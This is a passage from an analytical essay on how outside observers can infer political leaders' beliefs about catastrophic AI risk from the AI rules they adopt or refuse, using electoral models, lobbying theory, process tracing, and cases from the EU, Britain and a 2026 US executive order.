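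Slow feedback, by contrast, makes pandering easier to sustain. At a ratio of 1.8, pandering by every official can persist only if voters have less than about a 22% chance of learning before the election whether the choice was right. That chance is probably small for a rule against catastrophe.

Even if a leader ignores voters, the decision to adopt a rule depends on how the leader weighs two possible mistakes as well as on what they believe about risk. *When Do Elections Promote Policy Moderation by Privately-Informed Officials?* (Canes-Wrone and Shotts, 2005) models officials who can fail to adopt a necessary policy or adopt an unnecessary one, and who differ in which mistake they mind more. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will adopt a rule if they think a missing safeguard would be at least nine times as bad as a needless one. Another leader who thinks catastrophe is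 more likely, but hates slowing the economy, may refuse. Elections also affect the decision, and when voters can't see a policy's consequences, elections push all officials in the same direction.

It is less certain how far real politicians behave like this. *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (2015) reports a laboratory test in which voters created the incentives that theory predicts, but in a weaker form. The people playing politicians failed to take advantage of those incentives, though they were not career politicians. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that households pay less for electricity in American states that elect their regulators, which suggests that elections affect officials' decisions.

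Pandering may also be weaker in groups. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who deliberate in private and may misrepresent their evidence to get a popular policy through. As the group grows, each politician has less to gain from misrepresenting evidence because each bears less of the responsibility. A rule from a large cabinet might therefore reflect its members' information better than a rule from a single president, although outsiders would find it harder to tell which members were concerned.

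### Defying opinion for votes

A leader who defies public opinion isn't necessarily sincere, because in the same models politicians can pander by defying it as well as by following it, and have electoral reasons to do so.

Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts found that an executive can sometimes improve the chance of re-election with a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters. They call this "fake leadership". Devdariani notes that it requires voters to learn more about the results of one policy than of the other. When voters themselves choose what to investigate, they mostly look into unpopular decisions, and fake leadership disappears. For example, a president might be far enough ahead to lose only if something visibly goes wrong. A popular AI law could send companies abroad within months, while the harm from having no law might take years to appear. Refusing the law would then be politically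 safer, even if the president privately thought it necessary.

Candidates may also exaggerate. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2024) models two candidates who each have private information and commit to a policy before the vote. Suppose voters initially put some danger at 0, and each candidate gets a separate briefing that puts it at 3. The briefings are unreliable, so each candidate discounts the figure to 1.5 and proposes a policy to match. Voters who can work out both briefings from the two proposals have twice the evidence and put the danger at 2. They would then prefer a stricter policy than either candidate proposed, so both candidates have a reason to go further than they think right.

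This model also has an equilibrium in which both candidates ignore their briefings and propose what voters already wanted. Earlier work that allowed only two policies found that candidates had a motive to pander. Exaggeration therefore seems more likely in arguments over how strict an AI rule should be than in arguments over whether to have one.

Even a little of this behaviour makes a leader's choice less revealing. With strong pressure against the rule, the posterior probability that a leader who adopted it was concerned was 87%, because only 2% of unconcerned leaders would adopt it. If 10% would do so to look bold, the posterior drops to 56%. Refusals under strong pressure for the rule are affected too. If a tenth of the leaders of each kind who would have adopted it refuse in order to look independent, the posterior after a refusal rises from 13% to 18%. Analysts should be wary of any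 conclusion that depends on a certain kind of leader almost never doing something.

Leaders' actions may reveal more about their beliefs when they have less need to protect their reputations. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, argue that concern for reputation pushes all politicians toward what a politician who shares voters' views would do. A politician whose views are already known has less reason to do this and can respond more to events. For example, Richard Nixon could open relations with China because nobody suspected a famous anti-communist of being soft on communism. They also mention Barack Obama, who said in his second term that he could speak more freely because he didn't have to run again. By this reasoning, an AI rule from a leader well known for dismissing AI fears would deserve attention, at least if no lobby had asked for it.

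### Rules that companies want

Lobbies are often harder for a foreign government to see than public opinion, and they can produce a rule that neither voters nor leaders care much about. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it to benefit themselves. A government can forbid competition, which a company can't do on its own. An industry that received cash would have to share it with every newcomer, so it would often rather have the government keep newcomers out. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not approved a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

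Another of Stigler's examples, state limits on the size and weight of trucks, looks more like a safety rule. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the railways specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't match. They were also looser where the roads were better, as you'd expect if governments were trying to protect their roads. Both lobbying and public interest shaped the rules.

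Stigler borrowed the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a scattered public (ProMarket, 2021). Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, so they should find it easy to organise if a rule would help them all.

Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is too strong, according to a later essay in ProMarket. Stigler conceded that governments impose some regulations on unwilling industries. The economist Sam Peltzman takes the milder view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour big companies, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug makers can afford the trials that American regulators require before approving a drug far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer but drove many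 small banks out of business.

Peltzman's version fits AI rules better. Safety tests might prevent a disaster and also cost more than a start-up could pay, so support from a large developer doesn't prove that a rule is a sham. An exemption for small developers doesn't rule out lobbying either, since Stigler found that small firms often do well in political bargains. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest got quotas equal to 3.8%.

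Companies lobby more successfully when someone else supplies a moral argument. The economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the American government in 1976 and was surprised to find that some industries feared losing costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competition for a day.

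An AI licensing law could have the same two kinds of supporter. A leader who dismissed the risk of human extinction could sign it to please both the campaigners who feared extinction and the large developers lobbying for the law in private. Analysts who saw that the public was quiet but missed the lobbying would use the wrong row of the table and get 72% instead of 36%. If the large developers had privately opposed the law and analysts missed that, their estimate would be too low.

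The moral argument that succeeds can still reveal something about the leaders. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by an economist who served in several administrations, finds that the winning arguments vary widely from one administration to another. If campaigners drop the subject of extinction and win by talking about national security, they have probably learned what the people in charge want to hear. Yandle also thought that individuals and their ideas could make a great difference. His example was Alfred Kahn, an economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board and pushed to open up the airline industry, which the board had protected for decades.

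### When pressure and belief affect each other

Pressure often changes what leaders believe as well as what they do, which the calculation so far has left out. Campaigners bring arguments as well as votes, and a leader who meets them for a year may come to agree with them. A serious accident might frighten both voters and leaders. In either case, concern would be more common among leaders under strong pressure than among leaders in general.

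The analysts should then raise their prior when they see the campaign. If it persuades a fifth of the leaders who would otherwise have been unconcerned, the prior rises from 30% to 44%. Adoption of the popular rule then raises the estimate to 50%, compared with 36% when the prior was 30%. But the campaign accounts for 14 points of the 20-point increase and the rule for only six. If opponents instead talk a third of concerned leaders out of their fears, the prior falls to 20%, and the posterior after a leader adopts the unpopular rule drops from 87% to 79%.

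Leaders may learn less from pressure than this suggests. In Maskin and Tirole's model, when finding out which action was right took effort, officials facing re-election were less willing to make that effort than those who weren't. An official who intends to do the popular thing has more use for a poll than for expert advice. Such a leader might sign a law meant to prevent catastrophe without having formed a view on whether catastrophe was likely.

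Influence also runs from leaders to the public. A worried president with a reluctant legislature might give speeches about AI, publish intelligence findings and encourage campaigners, then sign the law that voters are now demanding. Discounting the law because it was popular would throw away evidence, since the president helped to make it popular. The calculation needs another factor for how often each kind of leader ends up under strong pressure, S:

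$$\frac{P(C\mid R,S)}{P(U\mid R,S)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(S\mid U)}\times\frac{P(R\mid S,C)}{P(R\mid S,U)}$$

Suppose 60% of concerned leaders face strong pressure for the rule, because they encourage that pressure, but only 30% of unconcerned leaders do. The odds that a leader is concerned are then 3/7 × 2 × 9/7, or about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52%.

But a leader who cares nothing about catastrophe might stir up fear of AI because it wins votes. If strong pressure builds up under 60% of unconcerned leaders and only 30% of concerned ones, seeing a leader adopt the rule lowers the analysts' probability that the leader is concerned from 30% to 22%. The polls and the law could look identical in both cases, so analysts would need to find out whether the leader took up the issue before it was popular or only once it could win votes.

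## Reading the record behind a rule

To find out whether a leader took up AI safety before it could win votes, a researcher mostly has to establish dates. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means looking within a single case for evidence that fits one explanation of an event better than its rivals. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), advises starting with a plain narrative or a timeline, because nobody can explain a sequence of events without first describing each step properly.

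Analysts building a timeline of an AI rule should first add the pressures on the leader, and then any signs of what the leader believed. They can learn much more from an appointment or a veto once they know what the leader's supporters wanted at the time.

### Reconstructing the pressure

The timeline should begin with the oldest surviving draft and whoever wrote it. Politicians sometimes say who helped them. In December 2025, the MP who opened a British parliamentary debate on AI safety thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI for help in preparing, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). A month later, Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords that ControlAI, another campaign group, had supported him in preparing his speech (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Most politicians don't disclose such help, so analysts usually have to compare a bill's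 wording with what campaigners and companies published earlier.

The next step is to find out when the leader began supporting the rule. A leader who promised it while the polls were flat and donors were hostile had some reason other than pressure from voters or donors. If the leader signed on only a week before the final vote, the reason may have been just that the rule looked likely to pass.

Successive drafts show what legislators cut, and letters or meeting logs may show who asked for it. In September 2022, for example, OpenAI sent European officials a paper, made public the following year, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. But a cut that matches a company's request doesn't prove that the company caused it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can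 suit a group without the group having captured the regulator.

Lobbying records have gaps too. American lobbyists report every quarter which issues they worked on and which agencies they contacted, but not what they asked for. British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, usually months later and with only a few words on what each meeting was about.

Public comments on proposed American regulations are easier to study because agencies post most of them online. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then analysed the 2,664 that were long enough and not copies of one another. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited roughly 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. This doesn't mean businesses had less influence,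 because they have a large advantage in the press, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. A company whose comment cited few sources may have made its case there instead.

Agencies' replies to comments aren't a reliable guide either. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may be answering comments mainly to protect a rule in court.

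Votes on amendments are usually more informative than the final vote, because members who tried to weaken a bill may still support it if it is going to pass anyway. Analysts should also check how much pressure legislators thought they were under. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions shape policy more than a popular mandate does. In that case, an analyst's time is better spent studying donors, companies and officials than more polls.

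### What each explanation predicts

Two theories of policymaking help analysts decide what to look for. One is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier introduced in 1988 and later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. In their account, advocacy coalitions last for a decade or more, and their members share three layers of beliefs. The deepest are general values, such as how far to trust markets. Above those are beliefs about the policy area, such as the belief that a government should be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model. The shallowest concern details, such as how many days a company should have to report an accident.

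Coalitions bargain away details fairly readily but give up their main policy beliefs only under great strain. Large policy changes usually need an outside shock, such as an accident or a change of government, though coalitions also learn from evidence over the years. So if a coalition won an AI rule, the record should show the same organisations making much the same demand under several governments, and successive drafts that lose details but keep the central duty.

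John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives individuals and luck a larger role. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately and come together only for short periods, which he called policy windows. A policy entrepreneur keeps a proposal ready and attaches it to whatever problem has caught people's attention. Legislative entrepreneurs do this from inside a legislature.

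A proposal is therefore often older than the problem it officially solves. If a scandal about chatbots revives a licensing bill that campaigners wrote three years earlier, foreign analysts will find the campaigners' fear of extinction in the text, although most of the legislators who backed the bill did so because of the scandal.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
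|---|---|---|
| The leader's own fear | The leader raises catastrophe early and protects the clauses aimed at it | The leader trades those clauses away first |
| Voters | Polls and press coverage shift before the leader does | Voters hardly notice the issue |
| Interest groups | Drafts change after meetings, in favour of a few companies | The rule hurts the companies with the best access |
| Advocacy coalition | The same groups and officials seek the same duty for years | The supporters had no contact before the final weeks |
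| Legislative entrepreneur | One legislator brings back earlier versions and finds the votes | The bill moves just as fast without that legislator |

### Evidence of belief away from the rule

Private remarks are the most direct evidence of what leaders believe, but they tend to become public too late to be useful. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He had little reason to pretend in a diary, but the diaries came out only in 2007, long after they could have helped anyone in Moscow. In the same entry he concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Even if Soviet officials had read the entry at the time, they would have learned more about Reagan's fear than about what he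 would do with it.

Appointments are easier to observe. The appointment of a testing agency's head is stronger evidence of a leader's beliefs if the leader chose the person, if that person had already argued for slowing AI development, and if the appointee can stop anything. Budgets are also useful evidence, especially in a lean year, when a leader has to make cuts and decides whether to spare the safety laboratory.

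Choices that leaders make in private are even better evidence of what they believe, because those choices would not win votes. A leader might ask for a second classified briefing on loss of control, or quietly order the army to stop testing a system. Foreign governments usually need intelligence services to learn of such choices.

Leaders also reveal something about what they believe when they anger their own supporters. After Reagan signed the INF Treaty, American conservatives ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain. A leader who only wanted popularity could have found a safer way to get it, though Reagan was in his last term and had less to lose than most. In AI policy, the equivalent would be a president who imposed binding tests on companies whose owners had funded the campaign.

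All of this evidence could have other explanations. A leader may appoint a worried scientist because a party faction wanted the appointment, and a safety budget may really be industrial policy. The next step is to ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the leader weren't worried at all.

### Evidence a hypothesis must pass, and evidence that nearly proves it

Collier sorts evidence by how it affects a hypothesis. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to stay in consideration, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving the hypothesis, while failing weakens it only somewhat.

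Suppose the hypothesis is that a prime minister backed an AI law out of fear that humans would lose control of the technology. For this to be true, the prime minister must have heard of that danger before backing the law. If briefing papers and aides' accounts show that nobody raised it until months later, the hypothesis fails this hoop test. Passing the test would support the hypothesis only weakly, because nearly every prime minister who receives briefings on AI would pass it too.

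A smoking gun might be a confidential note in which the prime minister orders ministers to keep an unpopular testing duty, gives loss of control as the reason, and accepts that the party's largest donor will be furious. Such a note would be very hard to explain unless the fear was real. Its absence would prove little, since few leaders write such things down. In the earlier calculation, hoop evidence is almost certain to appear if the hypothesis is true. Smoking-gun evidence is almost certain not to appear if the hypothesis is false.

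Most evidence about leaders, typically a speech about AI danger, meets only the weakest of Collier's tests, which he calls a straw in the wind. Several pieces of such evidence can add up to a good case, but only if they are independent. Five speeches by the same speechwriter should count for little more than one. Collier's strongest test, the doubly decisive one, confirms one hypothesis and eliminates all the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does that in politics, so investigators try to reach the same result by ruling out rival explanations one at a time.

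Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes rules out two suspects in the killing of a horse trainer and concludes that a racehorse did it. The method works less well for AI rules because, unlike the suspects in the story, the explanations don't exclude each other. Even if an analyst proves that lobbyists wrote a bill, the president who signed it may still have feared a catastrophe.

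The class of a piece of evidence also depends on what the analyst assumes. Suppose a president appoints a critic of fast AI development to run the country's AI laboratory. An analyst who believes the president makes such choices personally and knew the critic's views might treat the appointment as nearly a smoking gun. An analyst who thinks the chief of staff picked a name from a list would call it a straw in the wind.

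Missing evidence tells us little unless we would expect to find it if it existed. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British research centre on higher education, borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for coins, where finding none is good evidence that none are there. Similarly, if a minister's published diary should list every meeting with outside groups, the absence of AI campaigners from it is informative. But the absence of a worried remark from a politburo means almost nothing if nobody outside ever hears what its members say to each other.

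TASO adds that someone who changes a hypothesis to fit awkward facts should test the new version separately, and that this matters more the larger the change. For example, analysts might expect a worried leader to raise AI in cabinet, find that the leader never did, and decide that the leader was keeping quiet for tactical reasons. They would then need some evidence that the silence was tactical.

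### Brussels: a law that changed as it grew

The final text of the European Union's AI Act covers dangers that its first draft did not, which makes the Act easy to misread. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI in July 2019, before taking office as president of the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. The draft was organised around uses of AI. It would have banned some, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. It contained no special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

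Extinction was not a prominent subject in European politics when von der Leyen promised a law. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority followed in May 2023. Von der Leyen read that sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023, more than four years after her promise.

The hypothesis that fear of extinction produced the original proposal therefore does badly on a hoop test. Dates alone can't settle this, because some people were worried much earlier. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, asked the Commission to bring general-purpose systems into the law. The draft's content is stronger evidence. It covered uses of AI such as job applications but not the models themselves, and someone who feared losing control of a powerful model would be unlikely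 to leave those out.

The Parliament and the member governments added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations that led to a deal in December 2023. The final text, Regulation 2024/1689, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems keeping models aligned with human intent.

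The dates allow for fear having produced this part of the law, but the success of ChatGPT or worry about dependence on American companies could also have produced it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments use such rules to promote national interests as they compete with each other, while companies try to capture the rules for themselves. Not all the heads of government who would matter most in a race supported this part of the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on the underlying models with codes of conduct, and European developers lobbied for the change. A Chinese or American analyst who inferred from the final text that "Europe" feared catastrophe would have missed that its three largest economies had tried to weaken that part.

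The duties on models began to apply in August 2025. A code of practice published in July lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk uses, which made up most of the original draft.

### London: concern without a law

Britain under Rishi Sunak is the opposite case. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) recounts that the government published a white paper that year promising "a pro-innovation approach" to AI, and left regulation to existing regulators. In October, a week before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak said in a speech at the Royal Society that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the statement on extinction, but also told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He said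 Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made no sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

A speech is weak evidence of belief, particularly from a prime minister who wanted the summit to succeed and AI companies to come to London. Some of Sunak's other choices are more informative. In June 2023 the government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, would lead a new taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". A government interested only in pleasing the companies would probably have picked someone else.

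The taskforce's £100 million is more ambiguous evidence. When the government first announced the money in April, it stressed British capabilities and wider use of AI as well as safety. Under Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

Parliament wasn't demanding a law at the time. In a YouGov survey of MPs for Appraise, 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Sunak therefore risked little by refusing to legislate. In the previous section's invented example, a refusal under little pressure cut the chance that a leader was concerned from 30% to 16%. Analysts who relied on that inference alone would have got Sunak wrong, or at least ignored the best evidence about him. The record fits a leader who took the danger seriously but gave it a low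 probability, and who preferred a late law to a premature one. In February 2024 the government wrote that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once people understood the risks better.

Sunak lost office that July. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. The public seemed supportive, since a poll covered by TIME in February 2025 found that British people wanted far stricter AI rules than their government was offering. But the next real step came from backbenchers in 2026, when eleven MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would create emergency powers and require a report on possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligent AI. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*,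 this was the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. Parliament had not yet debated the amendment when that article appeared. So Britain has had a concerned leader and a supportive public, but neither has led to a law of this kind.

### Asking politicians directly

Analysts might try asking politicians what they think instead of inferring it from the record behind a rule. Several people looked for politicians' stated views in 2025 and 2026, mostly in the United States and mostly by reading public statements.

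Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) used one AI model to search for statements by every member of Congress and another to score them. Roe found about 20 members who took the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) seriously, though several of them worried only about losing to China. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members.

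By November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, had counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress whose statements took catastrophic risk seriously, far more than the earlier count. An AI model did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives. The two counts used different questions and scales, so they don't show an eightfold rise in concern. They may show some rise, since far more members had said something by the autumn. But a reader of Roe's post who worked in politics warned that members can voice concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

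The Washington news outlet NOTUS went further in *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. It sorted 256 members by attitude and emailed every member to ask whether it had placed them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. The project measured attitudes to AI in general, though, so a member who is negative about AI may be thinking of electricity prices rather than catastrophic risk.

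Politicians can say things in small meetings that they leave out of speeches. At a little-noticed House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Other members worried about fake pornography and federal workers' use of chatbots. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez was working for ControlAI, and politicians who accept a campaigner's invitation aren't a random sample.

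The best figures on catastrophic risk come from a survey of 111 national security professionals, including current and former civilian officials, military officers and technical experts. A think tank conducted it between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Forty per cent gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

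The respondents answered in confidence, so they had less reason to please anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) notes that they strongly favoured mandatory regulation, though few such experts had called for it publicly. If private and public views often differ in this way, counts of public statements will miss some of the concern inside government. But people who are already worried may be more willing to answer 70 questions about AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute supported the work.

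None of these surveys reaches the leaders who would decide how a state acts in a race. A third of the Institute's respondents had worked in the Executive Office of the President, but the published results combine them with everyone else and don't separate current staff from former. None of the surveys covers Chinese officials.

### Seeing one mind where there are many

Even with a good record, analysts tend to treat a foreign government as a single person. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this habit in "Hypotheses on Misperception" (1968) and at greater length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Governments see each other's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents inside their own government, but they see only what another government ends up doing, so it looks deliberate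 to them.

It is a mistake to read a ministry's AI standard, a senator's bill and a safety institute's warning as parts of one national plan. Jervis also thought that states confuse the position of another country's foreign ministry with that of its whole government, because the foreign ministry supplies most of their information about it. Diplomats whose job is to discuss AI safety with foreigners may well be more worried about it than the officials who buy the computing power.

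Jervis argued that governments also take too much credit when a rival does something they like. American officials who had spent a year pressing Beijing on AI safety would be tempted to see a new Chinese law as the result, even if Chinese ministries had drafted it for their own reasons. A simple precaution is to record who each piece of evidence came from. If most of those people won't be consulted in a crisis, the file contains little evidence about the leader, however long it is.

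The assumption that a rule reflects one person's thinking is sometimes close to right, as when one leader dominates a small group and has made AI a personal project. Analysts should have to show this from appointments and overruled objections before they rely on the assumption.

### Planted stories and last visitors

People often leak information because they want it published, so a leak isn't reliable just because it looks secret. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Saturday Evening Post quoted an unnamed official as saying that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich". Stevenson had suggested trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but President John F. Kennedy had himself secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey. The story made Kennedy look firmer than he had been and Stevenson look weak. The Soviet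 government knew about the deal, but any other government that relied on the article would have underestimated Kennedy's willingness to compromise.

A leak that a president is privately terrified of AI might come from an aide who wants to calm campaigners, or from one who wants to make the president look weak. Analysts should ask who gained from the story and whether that person would have told it even if it were false. The story is more credible if it embarrasses its source, or if it matches a document written before anyone had a reason to invent the story.

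The last person to speak to a leader is also not necessarily the one who prompted the leader to act. Lord Fairfax's debate is a small example. ControlAI had helped with his speech and had been briefing members of the Lords for about a year before. Yet the question he put down for the debate, which the House of Lords Library reproduces, refers to a recent warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that might evade human control. Someone who read only the question could conclude that MI5 prompted the debate. Fairfax himself said that the MI5 warning only followed earlier ones by scientists and company heads.

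The last person to visit a head of government before a decision may get credit for it, and often has a reason to tell the press about the visit. But the leader may have already decided and invited a sympathetic scientist to confirm the decision. Analysts can check whether the policy was in a draft before the meeting, and whether the same visitor had made the same case earlier without any effect.

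Tracing an idea to its originator doesn't help much either. Kingdon warned that the search never ends, since every proposal has some earlier source, and thought it more useful to ask why an idea caught on when it did. For a leader who adopted an AI rule after a scientist's visit, that means finding out what had changed since the previous scientist's visit, which led to no rule.

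## The White House in 2026: a rule cancelled, then signed

On 21 May 2026 Donald Trump refused to sign an executive order on advanced AI, and twelve days later he signed almost the same text. Foreign analysts rarely see a case this close to an experiment. Because the order hardly changed, they can focus on what changed around it, such as who had spoken to Trump and what the companies were willing to accept.

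Trump began 2025 with an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). At the end of the year, he signed an order aimed at state AI laws. Shortly before signing it, he wrote that the country needed "only One Rulebook" to stay ahead, according to National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025).

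### Mythos and the draft order

Concern inside the administration grew after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic gave Mythos only to the government and a small group of companies because it feared hackers would use the model against critical infrastructure. When Anthropic wanted to expand the group, the White House reportedly stopped it on national security grounds.

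Officials split into three camps over what to do next, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, wanted as little interference as possible. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

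Agencies were also fighting over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department already had a centre that tested models for the main developers, and the intelligence agencies wanted the job too. When Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, Wiles publicly rebuked him. In these accounts, officials were worried, but mostly about who might get hold of the models, and no camp wanted developers to build stronger models more slowly.

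The draft order followed the Wiles and Bessent approach. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected partners could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. One clause stated that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing. Most of the rest of the order directed agencies to strengthen their own computer systems.

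A president who did not fear an AI catastrophe could still have signed this rule. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it was about as mild as a federal response to the risk could be, and Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured it.

### Three hours before the ceremony

The White House had invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in.

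Sacks had called Trump that morning. The call surprised the staff, because Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. According to Kahn, Sacks told Trump that voluntary review would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied the accounts of his role.

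Trump said he postponed the signing because the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* reports that he also said AI was bringing in jobs and the order "could have been a blocker". An anonymous source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Other people told Nextgov that several chief executives couldn't make it to the ceremony.

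The scheduling explanation is the easiest to test. If a scheduling conflict had been the real problem, the White House would probably have picked another day and kept the text. Instead, aides reopened the text and Trump signed it privately, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump's dislike of regulation is harder to separate from the phone calls. His stated reason closely matches the argument Sacks made to him, so he may have been repeating it. But he had spent the previous year cancelling rules, and Sacks may only have given him a reason to do what he already wanted. The anonymous source isn't much help, because anyone who calls a policy something "doomers wanted" probably opposed it and would like people to think the president did too.

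Trump was also under pressure from the other side. That same week, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking for compulsory testing and government approval of powerful models before release. Polls suggested that most Republican voters agreed. His refusal is still weaker evidence that he was unconcerned about catastrophic risk than refusing a popular rule would usually be, because some of the richest people in the country were pushing against such rules and could phone him.

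### Thirty days instead of ninety

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed order with the May draft and found two notable differences. The government would get access for up to 30 days instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also named the secretary of commerce among the officials whom the drafters of the testing scheme had to consult. The May draft had named only the head of a standards agency inside the Commerce Department.

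In the official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often described them as a period before public release, but the public might have to wait longer, since those partners would get the model first.

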